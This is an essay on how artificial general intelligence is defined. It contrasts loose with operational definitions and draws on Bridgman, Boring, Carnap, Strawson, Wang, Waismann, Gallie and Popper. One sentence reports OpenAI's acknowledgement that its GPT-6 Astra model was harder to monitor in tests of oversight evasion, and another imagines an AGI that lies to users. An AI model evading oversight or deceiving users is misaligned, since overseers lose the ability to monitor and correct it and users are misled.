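# Loose and operational definitions of general intelligence

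## General intelligence, and the ways in which its definitions differ

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an artificial system that can handle a wide range of cognitive tasks. People have never agreed on how wide the range must be or how well the system must do across it. When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, both said that AGI had arrived, but neither said what would count as AGI. The AI researcher Gary Marcus complained that Huang gave "no evidence and no definitions", according to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived' as OpenAI unveils GPT 6* (2026). Brockman personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition, according to Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra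 debuts*. At the same briefing he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", which Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, took as a sign that AGI is now a marketing term.

Whether Huang and Brockman were right depends a good deal on how one defines general intelligence. Some people favour a loose definition, under which a weak or flawed system can count as general and critics can then judge it on its merits. Others want criteria that could show a claim of general intelligence to be false. The disagreement is older than Astra and comes partly from what researchers first used the term for.

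### Narrow AI and the origin of "AGI"

A narrow AI system is made for one task or a fixed set of tasks. The usual example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 and could only play chess. In *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, the opening chapter of a book they edited in 2007, Pennachin and Goertzel also classed programs for medical diagnosis, driving, algebra and theorem-proving as narrow AI. They contrasted these with a program that could control itself and solve many kinds of complex problems in many domains. Goertzel (2007) believed he had picked up the phrase "narrow AI" from the futurist Ray Kurzweil.

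The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997). Gubrud used the term for machines that are at least as complex and fast as the human brain, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can be used in nearly every industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. They did not have to copy the brain or be conscious. He cared about whether machines could replace people, who get tired, make mistakes and resist being herded into senseless wars. A machine that could run a factory or plan a battle would remove those limits on an arms race.

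Goertzel and Pennachin came to the same phrase independently. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel recalls that around 2002 they were editing a book provisionally titled "Real AI", which he thought too controversial. He emailed friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded the laboratory DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Kurzweil's term, "strong AI", was available, but its opposite, "weak AI", seemed needlessly insulting to the builders of systems like Deep Blue. Philosophers also already used "strong AI" for a thesis about whether a machine that behaves as if it had a mind really has one. The new name had the advantage of echoing the *g* factor, the single quantity that many psychologists infer from the fact that people who do well on one set of mental tests tend to do well on others.

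In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says researchers adopted the term "AGI" because they thought their colleagues had lost sight of broadly capable machines while pursuing single tasks such as chess. Joanna Bryson, who was working in the field at the time, remembers it as a pejorative that separated researchers doing meaningful work from those making no progress. In both accounts, the term distinguished a research programme, which can continue for a long time without a test of success.

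In the preface to their 2007 book, Goertzel and Pennachin wrote that general intelligence did not mean exactly the same thing to all researchers and was "not a fully well-defined term". They offered a description instead of a definition, and jasmi.news' *agi (disambiguation)*, a short history of the term, reproduces it. An AGI, "loosely speaking", has a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control, can solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts, and can learn to solve new problems that it did not know about when it was created. The editors did not specify how much self-understanding is reasonable or how many contexts make a variety.

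*Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, makes a complaint common in 2026. It argues that the meaning of AGI stayed broadly stable for many years, and that people who now announce its arrival have weakened it. The complaint is partly right, because Goertzel and Pennachin's 2007 description included learning to deal with the unfamiliar, which high scores on well-known tests do not establish. But there was no original standard against which anyone could check a system. Gubrud wanted machines that could replace people in almost all industrial and military work, while Goertzel and Pennachin wanted a reasonable degree of several qualities, so a machine could meet their description and still fall far short of Gubrud's.

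### How exact a definition is, and how high its bar is

Definitions of AGI differ in exactness. A loose definition conveys the idea through descriptions and clear cases but gives no procedure for settling doubtful ones. An operational definition specifies the test or measurement that decides whether the term applies. A very loose example appears in jasmi.news, where a friend of the writer says that we will know AGI when we see it and compares this to a court case about obscenity. *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) recounts that Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta is trying to build AGI, has said he has no "one-sentence, pithy definition" of it.

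Definitions also differ in how much they require, regardless of how exact they are. A broad definition admits weak and flawed systems, while a demanding one admits only systems that match or exceed capable humans in nearly every area. People tend to confuse demandingness with exactness, perhaps because those who announce that AGI is here often have a loose and broad idea of it, while those who deny it often have a strict test in mind. Some definitions, however, are loose but demanding, and others are exact but broad.

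| | Broad (low bar) | Demanding (high bar) |
|---|---|---|
| **Loose** | A February 2026 commentary in *Nature*: "sufficient breadth and depth of cognitive abilities", with clear cases to show what is sufficient | Gubrud in 1997: machines that rival or surpass the brain and can replace human intelligence in nearly any industrial or military operation |
| **Operational** | The "coffee test": the machine enters a stranger's home and makes a pot of coffee | Nils Nilsson's "employment test": the machine can do the jobs that people ordinarily do |

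The *Nature* commentary concludes that AGI already exists in large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn chiefly by predicting the next word of a text. *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (Salvaggio, 2026) quotes the commentary at length in order to attack it. The commentary's bar is low because it measures these models against ordinary people, not against perfection or superintelligence. Someone who uses "AGI" to mean "the big AI thing", whatever it is that will change everything, uses the term as loosely as the commentary but sets a high bar, like Gubrud.

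The coffee test, often credited to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, which nearly any adult can do. A longer list of tests that an average human would pass would belong in the same cell. The bar is low only by human standards, because tasks that people find easy are often hard for machines, an observation known as Moravec's paradox. A language model with no body cannot even attempt the coffee test. Two definitions can therefore both be broad and still count different systems as generally intelligent.

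Nilsson, one of the early leaders of AI research, wrote about "human-level" AI rather than AGI, but his employment test is an example of a demanding operational definition. He proposed to measure progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines can do acceptably. To decide from that fraction whether AI has reached human level, somebody still has to set a cut-off, list the jobs and appoint a judge of what is acceptable. Definitions therefore differ in how exact they are, and many fall between loose and fully operational. One of these is the definition in OpenAI's charter, which Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* quotes as systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work".

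Some tests can confirm general intelligence but cannot rule it out. In the Turing test a program tries to pass for a human being in a typed conversation, and Pennachin and Goertzel regarded success at it as sufficient for general intelligence but not necessary. A generally intelligent machine without a body might well give itself away when talking about ageing or having the flu, just as people, they add, would do badly at impersonating a pocket calculator. Refuting a claim of AGI requires a condition that every AGI must meet, and on their view passing the Turing test is not such a condition.

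How exact a definition is and how demanding it is are somewhat related. A loose definition allows a range of thresholds, and readers can choose among them. jasmi.news calls the 2007 description an ambitious threshold, but a reader who interpreted "a reasonable degree" leniently could count many systems as AGI that its author would exclude. Two people can therefore accept the same loose definition and disagree about whether a machine is an AGI, without either being mistaken about the machine.

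### Breadth and level of skill

A definition of general intelligence can set requirements for both how intelligent a system must be and how general. Musser points out in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that these are independent. Pocket calculators are superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general despite being barely articulate. Goertzel had made the same distinction years earlier, and in a 2010 conference paper he formally defined generality separately from degree of intelligence. The distinction also applies to people. A doctoral graduate is more skilled than a child but arguably no more general, since both can hold a conversation, learn a new game, get bored with it and change the subject.

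How broad a system's abilities are depends on the level of performance required. If a system is scored in each of *n* domains, and *s<sub>i</sub>* is its score in domain *i*, its breadth at level *t* is the share of domains in which *s<sub>i</sub>* is at least *t*. In an invented example with ten domains, each scored out of ten, a child gets 2 in every domain, a graduate gets 9 in her own domain and 4 in the other nine, and a calculator gets 10 in arithmetic and 0 in the rest. At level 2, the child and the graduate both have a breadth of 100 per cent and the calculator has 10 per cent, which matches intuition. At level 9, the child's breadth falls to zero, and the graduate and the calculator both have 10 per cent.

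Breadth is always breadth at some level of skill, so a definition can become more demanding by requiring more domains or more skill in each. In practice, a definition can be demanding in one way and not the other. Earlier in 2026, Huang gave a working definition of AGI that R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* describes as modest: an AI agent that creates an app which goes viral, is briefly worth a billion dollars and then fades. This is much easier to check than his September announcement. It requires far more skill than most people have, but only one success in one line of business, so a fairly narrow program might meet it.

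At the other extreme, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, counts a system as generally intelligent if it has breadth, at almost any level of skill. "We got AGI when we started to have language," he told Musser. He argues that predicting the next word is a broad task, though it looks narrow, because a system must learn grammar and a great deal about the world to do it well. People can then ask an open-ended range of things of it. People who lose language through brain damage can often still do mathematics and play chess, but he says language and reasoning are not separate in this way in the models. He also thinks that many people who now say "AGI" mean superintelligence, which would make the level of skill part of the term's meaning.

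A definition of general intelligence cannot sensibly require complete breadth, because people do not have it. Pennachin and Goertzel judged human intelligence to be "not all that general". Most people estimate probabilities poorly in the abstract but much better when the same problem comes up in a familiar social situation, which suggests that the human mind is fitted to particular circumstances. The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that there is no such thing as general intelligence, in machines or in people, because abilities compete with one another. Young children's rapidly changing minds help them learn fast and flexibly but make them bad at long-term planning. If she is right that machines face similar limits, a definition that demands the highest skill in every domain at once may describe something nobody could build. Goertzel agrees that no real intelligence will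 be totally general, but replies that some systems are still more general than others, so the term remains useful for comparing them.

### Criticism of the system and criticism of the claim

People who argue for loose definitions and people who argue for operational ones both say they want to keep AGI open to criticism, but they often mean different kinds of criticism. A critic may accept that a system is an AGI but argue that it is a poor, unreliable or harmful one. A critic may instead dispute the claim that the system is an AGI, which requires some way to show that the claim is false.

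The same observation can be used to criticize a system or to dispute the claim that it is AGI. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not have to take in the entire Internet or use vast computing power on the simplest query. Bach gives this as a reason why present machines do not qualify as AGI. Agüera y Arcas could agree with all of it and still call the models AGI, but he would then be criticizing them as wasteful. The two men need not disagree about any facts about the models.

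Marcus's reply to Huang criticized the claim. Huang had given no criteria to check it against, so Marcus used his own ten-point definition and found that Astra met one or two of the points, according to Business Today. Huang could still answer that he had meant something else. Criticism of the system depends less on how AGI is defined. OpenAI acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor in tests of whether it could evade oversight, as Fried reports, and this is a serious fault under any definition.

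Some defenders of loose definitions suppose that every gain in precision leaves less room for criticism. Whether it does depends on the kind of criticism they mean. Criticizing a system as a bad example of AGI requires a threshold low enough for bad examples to meet, while criticizing the claim that a system is AGI requires a definition exact enough that the system could fail to meet it, however high or low the threshold is.

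## What philosophers have asked of a definition

The demand for criteria that a claim could fail to meet is older than AI. In the 1920s a psychologist and a physicist each tied a concept to the procedure for measuring it, and philosophers spent the next few decades arguing about how exact a concept should be and what people lose by making it exact. Hardly any of them had machines in mind, but intelligence was one of the earliest examples, and people who define AI today still borrow their criteria from this debate.

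### Bridgman's measuring rods and light beams

In *The Logic of Modern Physics*, the physicist Percy Bridgman (1927) set out what is now called operationalism. Einstein had shown that whether two events happen at the same time depends on the motion of the observer. Physicists had not suspected this, because they had treated simultaneity as a property of the two events alone. Bridgman thought they could have avoided the surprise by asking what they do when they judge two events to be simultaneous. He proposed to treat every concept this way: "the concept is synonymous with the corresponding set of operations". On this view, Newton's absolute time, which flows evenly regardless of anything external, is meaningless because nobody can say how to measure it.

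Bridgman's main example is length. To measure a house plot, a surveyor lays a rod along it, marks where the rod ends, moves the rod to the mark and counts the repetitions. For a large tract of land, he measures one base line with a tape, sights distant points from its two ends and calculates the other distances from the angles. He then has to assume that light travels in straight lines and that Euclid's geometry holds for light beams. Nobody can lay a rod to a star, so astronomers use angles, or rougher estimates from brightness for the remotest stars. Physicists calculate the distance between layers of atoms in a crystal by putting X-ray data into an equation from the wave theory of light. Bridgman concluded that a star's distance of 100,000 light years is a different kind of thing from a goal post's distance of 100 metres.

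One objection to defining a concept by the procedure used to measure it is that every new procedure defines a new concept. Bridgman accepted this and wrote that, strictly, each procedure should have its own name. Physicists keep the one word "length" because the procedures give the same results, within experimental error, wherever both can be used. He warned that more accurate measurements might one day show that the results differ.

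Critics thought this consequence was unacceptable. If the tape and the light beam measure two different things, a surveyor who finds that they disagree cannot say that one of them gives the wrong length, and a new instrument cannot be a better measure of the old quantity. Many practising physicists adopted the doctrine at first, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), but PhilPapers, an index of philosophical work, describes it as now widely rejected. Even the behaviourist B. F. Skinner wrote that Bridgman's claim of synonymy "cannot be taken literally", in a passage reproduced in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *The Operational Analysis of Psychological Terms*.

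One can accept the warning about extending a measurement to new cases without accepting the claim about meaning. Examiners designed the bar examination for people, and a person who passes it can usually also remember last week's client and notice a missing document. Giving the same examination to a language model is like switching from the rod to the light beam, but without the overlap between the two methods that justified the surveyor in using one word for both.

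### Boring and the intelligence tests

The dispute over intelligence tests reached the American press a few years before Bridgman's book, after the US Army tested its recruits during the First World War. In *The Mystery Of The "A" Men*, the journalist Walter Lippmann (1922) objected that an intelligence test does not measure intelligence the way a ruler measures length. People have learned to isolate length in things as different as soldiers and bricks, but he did not think they had done this for intelligence.

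The psychologist Edwin Boring, in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923), gave the field its most famous definition: "Intelligence is what the tests test." He meant it modestly, and not as a reply to Lippmann. People who retake a test score much as they did before, and those who do well on one test tend to do well on others, which is the pattern behind the *g* factor. Boring compared this common factor to the power of an engine, and he thought psychologists should have given it a technical name, since the everyday word "intelligence" covers so much more. The army's finding that the average American had a "mental age" of about fourteen had alarmed the public. On Boring's definition, it meant only that the capacity measured by the tests stops growing at about that age. Skill and knowledge go on accumulating, and some army surgeons who scored low were competent.

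*Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) cites Boring's line among criticisms of intelligence testing as circular. In its original context, the line limited what testers could claim, and Boring expected later observation to extend the definition.

Taken literally and permanently, however, the definition has odd consequences. Nobody can say that a test measures intelligence badly, because intelligence is defined as whatever the test measures. The question that psychologists later named construct validity, whether a test measures what it is meant to measure, cannot arise. Two tests that rank the same people differently measure two intelligences. The definition also gives no way to tell which tests are intelligence tests. Boring relied on the correlations among them, but whoever chose the tests to correlate must have used the everyday idea of intelligence. The literal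 reading also makes any program intelligent once its builders have trained it to do well on the questions. Critics could check whether the program got the score, but they could not argue that the score is poor evidence of intelligence.

### Carnap's explication, and Strawson's objection to it

Rudolf Carnap also wanted exact concepts, but exactness was only one of his four requirements for explication, his term for replacing a vague everyday concept with a more exact one made for a purpose. He explained explication most fully in the first chapter of *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*. Because the old concept is inexact, nobody can prove that a replacement is correct. One can only ask whether it is satisfactory, and whether it is more satisfactory than its rivals. Chen (2026) starts from this point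 to compare definitions of intelligence in *On the universal definition of intelligence*.

Carnap's four requirements are similarity to the old concept, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity. *On Strawson's Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy* (Pinder, 2018) illustrates them with Carnap's own example, the replacement of "warmer" by "temperature". The new concept is similar enough because things that feel warmer usually have a higher temperature. It is more exact because it has rules of application that refer to thermometers. It is fruitful, which for Carnap meant that it figures in many general statements, such as the law that connects the pressure and volume of a gas. It is also simple, although Carnap ranked simplicity below the other three. A definition can do well on some requirements and still be useless. Chen imagines defining intelligence as the time a person needs to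 run 100 metres, which is exact and simple but unrelated to what anyone meant by the word.

Carnap's other example is the word "fish", which in everyday speech once covered almost anything that lived in the sea, including whales and seals. Zoologists replaced it with a narrower class, which Carnap called Piscis, that excluded whales and seals. The new concept was better mainly because it was more fruitful. "Animal that lives in water" is not especially vague, but zoologists can say far more that is true of all Piscis than of everything that phrase covers. A better definition of general intelligence might likewise be no more precise than the old one but group together systems that have more in common.

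Sometimes, though, people want a definition mainly to settle a doubtful case. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union defined a planet as a body that orbits the Sun, has enough mass to be nearly round and has cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit. This definition kept eight planets and excluded Pluto, though no fact about Pluto had changed. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* treats it as a largely unproblematic explication.

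Carnap gave no precise definition of exactness, but he sympathized with the Norwegian philosopher Arne Naess's idea that one expression is more precise than another if it allows some of the other's interpretations and rules out the rest. The 2007 description of AGI, with its "reasonable degree" of self-understanding, would become more precise if it specified the degree, whether high or low.

Carnap developed these ideas to deal with probability. Scholars had spent years attacking one another's definitions, and Carnap suspected that they had started from different everyday concepts. Chen recounts that he sorted these into two, the degree to which evidence confirms a statement and the relative frequency of an event in the long run. He thought that no broader concept covered both, and gave them separate names. Gubrud was thinking of replacing people and Goertzel and Pennachin were not, so definitions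 of AGI may also need to be sorted by concept rather than judged as rival attempts to define the same one.

P. F. Strawson, an Oxford philosopher who preferred to study how people ordinarily use words, objected in 1963 that explication does not solve philosophical problems but only serves to "change the subject". He compared it to offering a textbook of physiology to someone who sighs that he wishes he understood the human heart. Pinder thinks people who quote these lines usually oversimplify the objection. Strawson did not object to exact concepts in science. He was concerned with puzzles that arise in everyday talk, such as whether an object that feels warm to one man and cold to another is really either. Measuring the object's temperature does not solve this puzzle. To solve it, a philosopher must find the mistake in the reasoning and explain why it was tempting, which requires studying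 the old concept.

Strawson also objected that to show a new concept is worth having, one must explain how it relates to the old one, and anyone who understands the old concept well enough to do this may wonder why it needs replacing. Carnap answered that ordinary language is like a pocket knife, useful for a hundred purposes, but that some jobs call for a microtome, an instrument that cuts tissue into very thin slices for the microscope.

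How far Strawson's objection applies to general intelligence depends on who is asking. An official who must decide which systems to inspect needs a rule, and it hardly matters to her if the rule departs from ordinary speech. But a man who wonders whether the chatbot he confides in understands him can't learn that from a score. The objection applies less to "AGI" than to "intelligence", because researchers coined "AGI" as a label for their own work and it has no long history of everyday use.

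### Wang's definition of AI and Stone's reply

In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the computer scientist Pei Wang separates dictionary definitions, which report how people use a word, from working definitions, which researchers use to state what they are trying to build. He judges working definitions of AI by Carnap's four requirements.

Wang takes similarity to mean that a definition of intelligence must include an average human being and allow for animals, machines and extraterrestrials, but should not be so broad that a program for sorting lists qualifies. He takes exactness to rule out definitions that rely on words like "mind" or "thinking" without defining them first. A builder can use a fruitful definition to decide which features of the human mind to reproduce and which to ignore.

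Wang then finds fault with most of the usual approaches. He argues that requiring a copy of the brain, or behaviour indistinguishable from a person's, is like requiring an aircraft to fly as a bird does. Defining intelligence as the ability to solve hard problems leaves open which problems require intelligence. Some people answer that they are the problems only a human mind can solve, but then each problem stops counting as soon as a program solves it. Wang has the same doubt about Nilsson's employment test, because he sees no reason why paid jobs in particular should require intelligence.

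Wang defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". An intelligent system has limited speed and memory, and new tasks can arrive at any moment and be about anything. It adapts by using its past experience to deal with them, and the attempt counts as adaptation even if the future turns out differently. A fixed ability, however impressive, is therefore the opposite of intelligence. Wang rejects human IQ tests for machines for the same reason. People are born with fairly similar abilities, so a person who solves more problems has probably learned better, but a programmer can build a machine that does well on the test and can learn nothing else.

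Peter Stone (2020), in *A Broader, More Inclusive Definition of AI*, accepts Wang's definition as one definition of AI but not as the only one. His "big tent" view is that the field benefits from many working definitions, and from research tied to none. He prefers to describe AI as a science and a set of technologies inspired by the way people sense, learn, reason and act, though the technologies usually work differently from people. He warns that definitions can exclude, and objects to using a narrow one to dictate what counts as AI. Wang had argued that policy makers need a clear definition. Stone answers that AI is not one thing and that governments should regulate its uses sector by sector.

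Stone also objected that Wang's definition fails Wang's own requirement of exactness, since a reader needs two and a half pages of explanation to know what its main words cover. He is right, and changing one of those words can change which systems count as intelligent. Xu (2024), in *What is Meant by AGI?*, kept most of Wang's wording but changed "insufficient" resources to "limited" ones to admit ordinary machine learning. Under the new wording, a typical machine-learning system counts as intelligent only while its developers are training it.

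But Stone's broad definition describes a field of research, and nobody could use it to tell whether a particular program is intelligent. Wang wanted a definition to guide a project, while Stone wanted to say what a discipline covers, so their aims are partly compatible. They differ more seriously over AGI. Wang reports that many AGI researchers believe general-purpose systems differ in kind from special-purpose ones, whereas Stone sees no need for a separate term.

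The four requirements alone do not determine which definition is best. Wang admits that they conflict and that each researcher decides subjectively how much weight to give each. Chen judged six definitions by the same requirements and preferred a different one from Wang's, which defines intelligence as the ability to predict the future combined with the ability to benefit from the predictions. Chen hopes that this will end the debate, which seems optimistic when two people using the same criteria have reached different answers. The requirements are more useful for finding weaknesses in a definition. Chen notes that a definition is probably imprecise if it relies heavily on words like "broad" and "deep", and the *Nature* commentary's "sufficient breadth and depth" is a clear example.

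### Waismann on the cases nobody foresees

Friedrich Waismann, who like Carnap had belonged to the Vienna Circle, argued in *Verifiability* (1945) that even an exact definition would have gaps. He imagined a creature that looks and behaves like a cat but then grows to a gigantic size or comes back to life after dying, and a substance that passes every chemical test for gold but gives off a new kind of radiation. The existing rules for using "cat" and "gold" do not determine whether the words apply, because nobody who used them had thought of such cases.

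Waismann distinguished vagueness from open texture, which he described as something like the possibility of vagueness. "Pink" is vague because people already hesitate over some shades, and a more accurate rule, such as a paint manufacturer's colour chart, could fix this. "Gold" is not vague in practice, but it has open texture because no list of tests can rule out every possible doubt about what counts as gold. Mathematical terms such as "triangle" are an exception because their definitions can be complete.

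Language models raise the same difficulty as Waismann's cat, though they are less strange. Someone writing about general intelligence in 1980 could reasonably have assumed that a machine able to discuss law, medicine and poetry would also be able to learn a new fact and remember it the next day. These abilities come together in people, so nobody needed a rule for a system that could discuss those subjects but not retain new facts. An operational test would have given an answer, since it returns a result for whatever takes it, but its designers would not have had such a system in mind. Open texture is therefore a reason to expect definitions to be revised, but it does not excuse a definition that leaves familiar cases undecided.

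### Gallie's essentially contested concepts

In *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956), W. B. Gallie argued that people can disagree endlessly about what some words mean without being confused or unreasonable. His examples were art, democracy, social justice and the Christian life. He listed conditions that such concepts meet, and one can check whether general intelligence meets them.

| Gallie's condition | Does general intelligence meet it? |
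|---|---|
| To apply the concept is to credit something with a valued achievement | Largely. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call intelligence a "thick" concept, which describes and evaluates at once |
| The achievement has several parts, and people value it as a whole | Yes: breadth, skill, learning and autonomy |
| People can reasonably rank the parts in different orders | Yes. The coffee test favours physical skill, and OpenAI's charter favours paid work |
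| The achievement can change with circumstances in ways nobody can predict | Yes, as language models have shown |
| Each side knows that others contest its use, and has some grasp of their criteria | Among researchers, yes. Executives who announce AGI without a definition give little sign of it |
| All sides accept the authority of an original example | Doubtful |
| Their rivalry plausibly helps to sustain or develop what was good in that example | Doubtful |

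Gallie added the last two conditions to separate essentially contested concepts from confused ones, where people use one word for different things and talk past each other. He thought of the original example as a tradition that the disputants themselves carry on, as modern democrats carry on the demands of earlier popular movements. The human mind is the obvious candidate, since nearly everyone in the debate appeals to it, but it does not fit because arguments about AGI do not sustain it. The 2007 description is no better a candidate, since Gubrud had used the term earlier for something else. The best argument for the final condition is Stone's claim that a field does better work when its members pursue rival definitions, though he offered this as an opinion and did not test it.

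General intelligence is contested, but by Gallie's standard the case that it is essentially contested is weak. Part of the dispute may be the kind of confusion that Carnap found over probability. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues are closer to Gallie because they attribute the disagreement to conflicting values. If they are right, a better test would not bring agreement, because people would still disagree about whether it tested the abilities that matter. Their argument is strongest where a definition has to choose, for example, between paid work and everything else people do.

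### Popper on precision

Karl Popper, best known for the view that a scientific theory must be open to refutation, thought exact definitions were overrated. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) he argued that scientists read a definition from right to left. Read this way, "A puppy is a young dog" introduces "puppy" as a short label for "young dog" and gives no information about the nature of puppies. He also argued that trying to make every term precise cannot succeed, because each definition contains further terms that need defining.

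Popper held that scientists can work with vague terms because they make sure that nothing important depends on the exact meaning of their words. "Sand dune" is vague, but a geologist can use it without trouble. If she needs a finer distinction, she can write about dunes between four and thirty feet high. In his autobiography, *Unended Quest*, Popper gave the general rule that one should never try to be more precise than the problem demands.

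Popper also disagreed with Bridgman about the lesson of Einstein's work. Bridgman thought that physicists had gone wrong over simultaneity by using the concept without specifying the operations behind it. Popper replied that the word had been clear enough. Physicists had tacitly made an assumption that would have been safe only if signals could travel infinitely fast, and Einstein removed it. If Popper is right, some problems that look like defects in a definition come from false beliefs about the world. One such belief may be that anything able to pass a professional examination must be able to do the job, which a sharper definition of intelligence would not have corrected.

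### What each would advise

Suppose a committee has to define general intelligence. Bridgman would tell it to publish a procedure and report results under that procedure's name. The committee could then report that a machine "does 60 per cent of the jobs on Nilsson's test" without having to add that the machine is intelligent. If the committee later changed the questions, Bridgman would want the same systems to take both versions before anyone compared the scores. Boring would also start from a test, and would then use correlations to check whether machines that do well on it also do well at other things, as people tend to.

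Carnap would first ask what the definition is for. If half the members wanted to forecast unemployment and half wanted to guide research, he would have them write two definitions with two names, and accept that each will exclude some systems people now call intelligent. Wang would also check that an average person meets the definition and a sorting program does not. Stone would ask the members not to use the definition to decide whose research counts. Strawson could let them proceed, provided they did not claim to have solved the puzzle of whether machines think.

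Waismann would advise deciding in advance who rules on cases the text does not cover. Gallie would want the members to admit which abilities they value most and defend that ranking, since others will rank them differently and may have good reasons.

Popper would ask whether the committee needs the term. If the committee worries that a system might run a power station badly when nobody is watching, engineers can test for that and leave "general intelligence" as vague as "sand dune". This is often good advice, but a committee cannot follow it when a contract or statute already contains the term and somebody has to say what it covers.

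## The argument for a broad definition: a flawed system can be judged as what it is

Anyone who has to say what "AGI" covers can set the bar low on purpose. A critic can then treat a weak system as a weak AGI, instead of waiting for a better one that deserves the name. Writers rarely state this argument whole, but its parts fit together like this:

1. Only something that is an AGI can be a bad AGI.
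2. If people reserve "AGI" for systems without serious flaws, every flaw they find shows only that AGI has not arrived yet, and nothing counts against AGI itself.
3. Present systems are general in the sense that researchers had in mind when they contrasted general with narrow AI.
4. So people should call these systems AGI and ask how good they are, and for whom.

Premise 1 rests on a point about the word "bad" from the philosopher Peter Geach's *Good and Evil* (1956), which was not about machines. Premise 2 generalizes a complaint in Diallo's *The Scotsman AI Fallacy* about excuses for AI's failures. Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, a former director of research at Google, argued for premise 3 and supplied most of the conclusion in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023). The *Nature* commentary of February 2026 defended premise 3 with newer evidence. The programmer Simon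 Willison made a similar case for the word "AI" in *It's OK to call it Artificial Intelligence* (2024). His reasoning helps to support the conclusion, but he would have rejected it, because he thought it beyond dispute that ChatGPT was not AGI.

### What makes something a bad AGI

Geach argued that "good" works differently from adjectives like "red". If one person sees that a distant object is red, and a colour-blind friend with sharper eyes sees that it is a car, together they can work out that it is a red car. They couldn't work out that it is a good car by combining the fact that it is good with the fact that it is a car. The noun supplies the standard for "good", as it does for "big", which is why a big flea is not a big animal. Geach held that "good" and "bad" always depend on a noun in this way, even when the speaker leaves the noun out. If someone calls a language model bad, we still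 need to know what it is a bad example of.

Premise 1 does not follow at once, because Geach also compared "bad" with "forged", and a forged banknote is not a banknote. If "bad" worked exactly like "forged", a bad AGI would not be an AGI. But Geach wrote only that "bad" is "something like" such an adjective. One of his examples was that food supports life, but we cannot infer that bad food does. Bad food may still be food. Similarly, a car with worn brakes is a bad car, but a car without an engine, wheels or seats is scrap metal. A flaw therefore makes something a bad X only if it leaves intact whatever makes the thing an X.

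This matters for AGI because people disagree about which flaws disqualify a system and which only make it a worse AGI. Someone who thinks an AGI must be reliable will compare an unreliable chatbot to the car without an engine. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig would compare it to the car with worn brakes. Premise 1 is consistent with both opinions, so it cannot help anyone choose between them.

Geach's own discussion also suggests that "bad AGI" may not mean much. A person who does not know what a hygrometer is for cannot know what makes one good, and Geach thought that words like "event" have too little content to provide any standard of goodness. People who have not agreed on what an AGI is for are in a similar position. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig sensibly propose to rate general intelligence on a scorecard with many dimensions. But those grades apply to particular abilities, such as translation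 or arithmetic, and a critic hardly needs the noun "AGI" to give them.

Critics can often judge a system under a more suitable category than AGI. A model that invents court cases is a bad legal researcher, whether or not it is an AGI. A thing can also do great harm without being a poor example of its kind. A nuclear missile, for example, may work perfectly even if it was a terrible thing to build. Premise 1 applies when a critic wants to call a system a poor AGI, but not when she wants to call it dangerous, unfair or useless for her job.

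### "That's not real AI"

Diallo's title refers to the "no true Scotsman" fallacy. In the usual example, a man says that no Scotsman puts sugar on his porridge, then meets one who does and says that person is no true Scotsman. Diallo sees the same move in replies to complaints about AI. When a user calls a system unreliable because it gave dangerous medical advice, its admirers reply that it is not real AI or that the user gave it the wrong instructions. Diallo thinks this lets the makers avoid accountability, and he suggests asking them why they sold the product as intuitive.

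The pattern is familiar from online arguments about AI, but it does not clearly favour a low bar. Diallo mainly complains that promoters of AGI change its meaning whenever someone tries to pin it down, so that it is an existential threat one day and a helper for spreadsheets the next. A demanding definition would prevent this just as well as a broad one, provided it was fixed in advance. A low bar matters most to a critic who wants to say "AGI gives bad medical advice" and not merely "this product gives bad medical advice", and it is not obvious what she gains by saying so.

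Premise 2 is also true only of a definition that rules out all serious flaws, and few people have proposed one. A system could meet the definition in OpenAI's charter by outperforming people at most economically valuable work, and still lie to its users or enrich only its owners. Demanding definitions therefore allow for bad AGIs, but they delay the day when anyone can identify one. That delay may be convenient for a company that sells its current products on the promise of future ones.

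A better complaint against demanding definitions is that they exclude most human beings. An AGI that could do anything a human can do on a computer would have to match a great physicist, a great novelist and a tax lawyer, and no person is all three. Eddy Keming Chen, the philosopher who led the *Nature* commentary (not the Chen who compared definitions by Carnap's requirements), makes a similar point about perfection. He told Johnson, who wrote about the commentary for the University of California, that people suppose an AGI must know everything and solve every problem, but no individual can do that.

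Even a requirement of average skill excludes nearly everyone if it applies to every task. A commenter on *AGI is Here*, a February 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, proposed that an AGI must do better than half of the human participants at every task anyone can define. Half of all people beat the median at any one task. If there were only twenty tasks, and skill at one had nothing to do with skill at another, about one person in a million (1 in 2<sup>20</sup>) would beat the median at all of them. Abilities tend to go together, so the real share would be larger, but with hundreds of tasks hardly anyone would pass.

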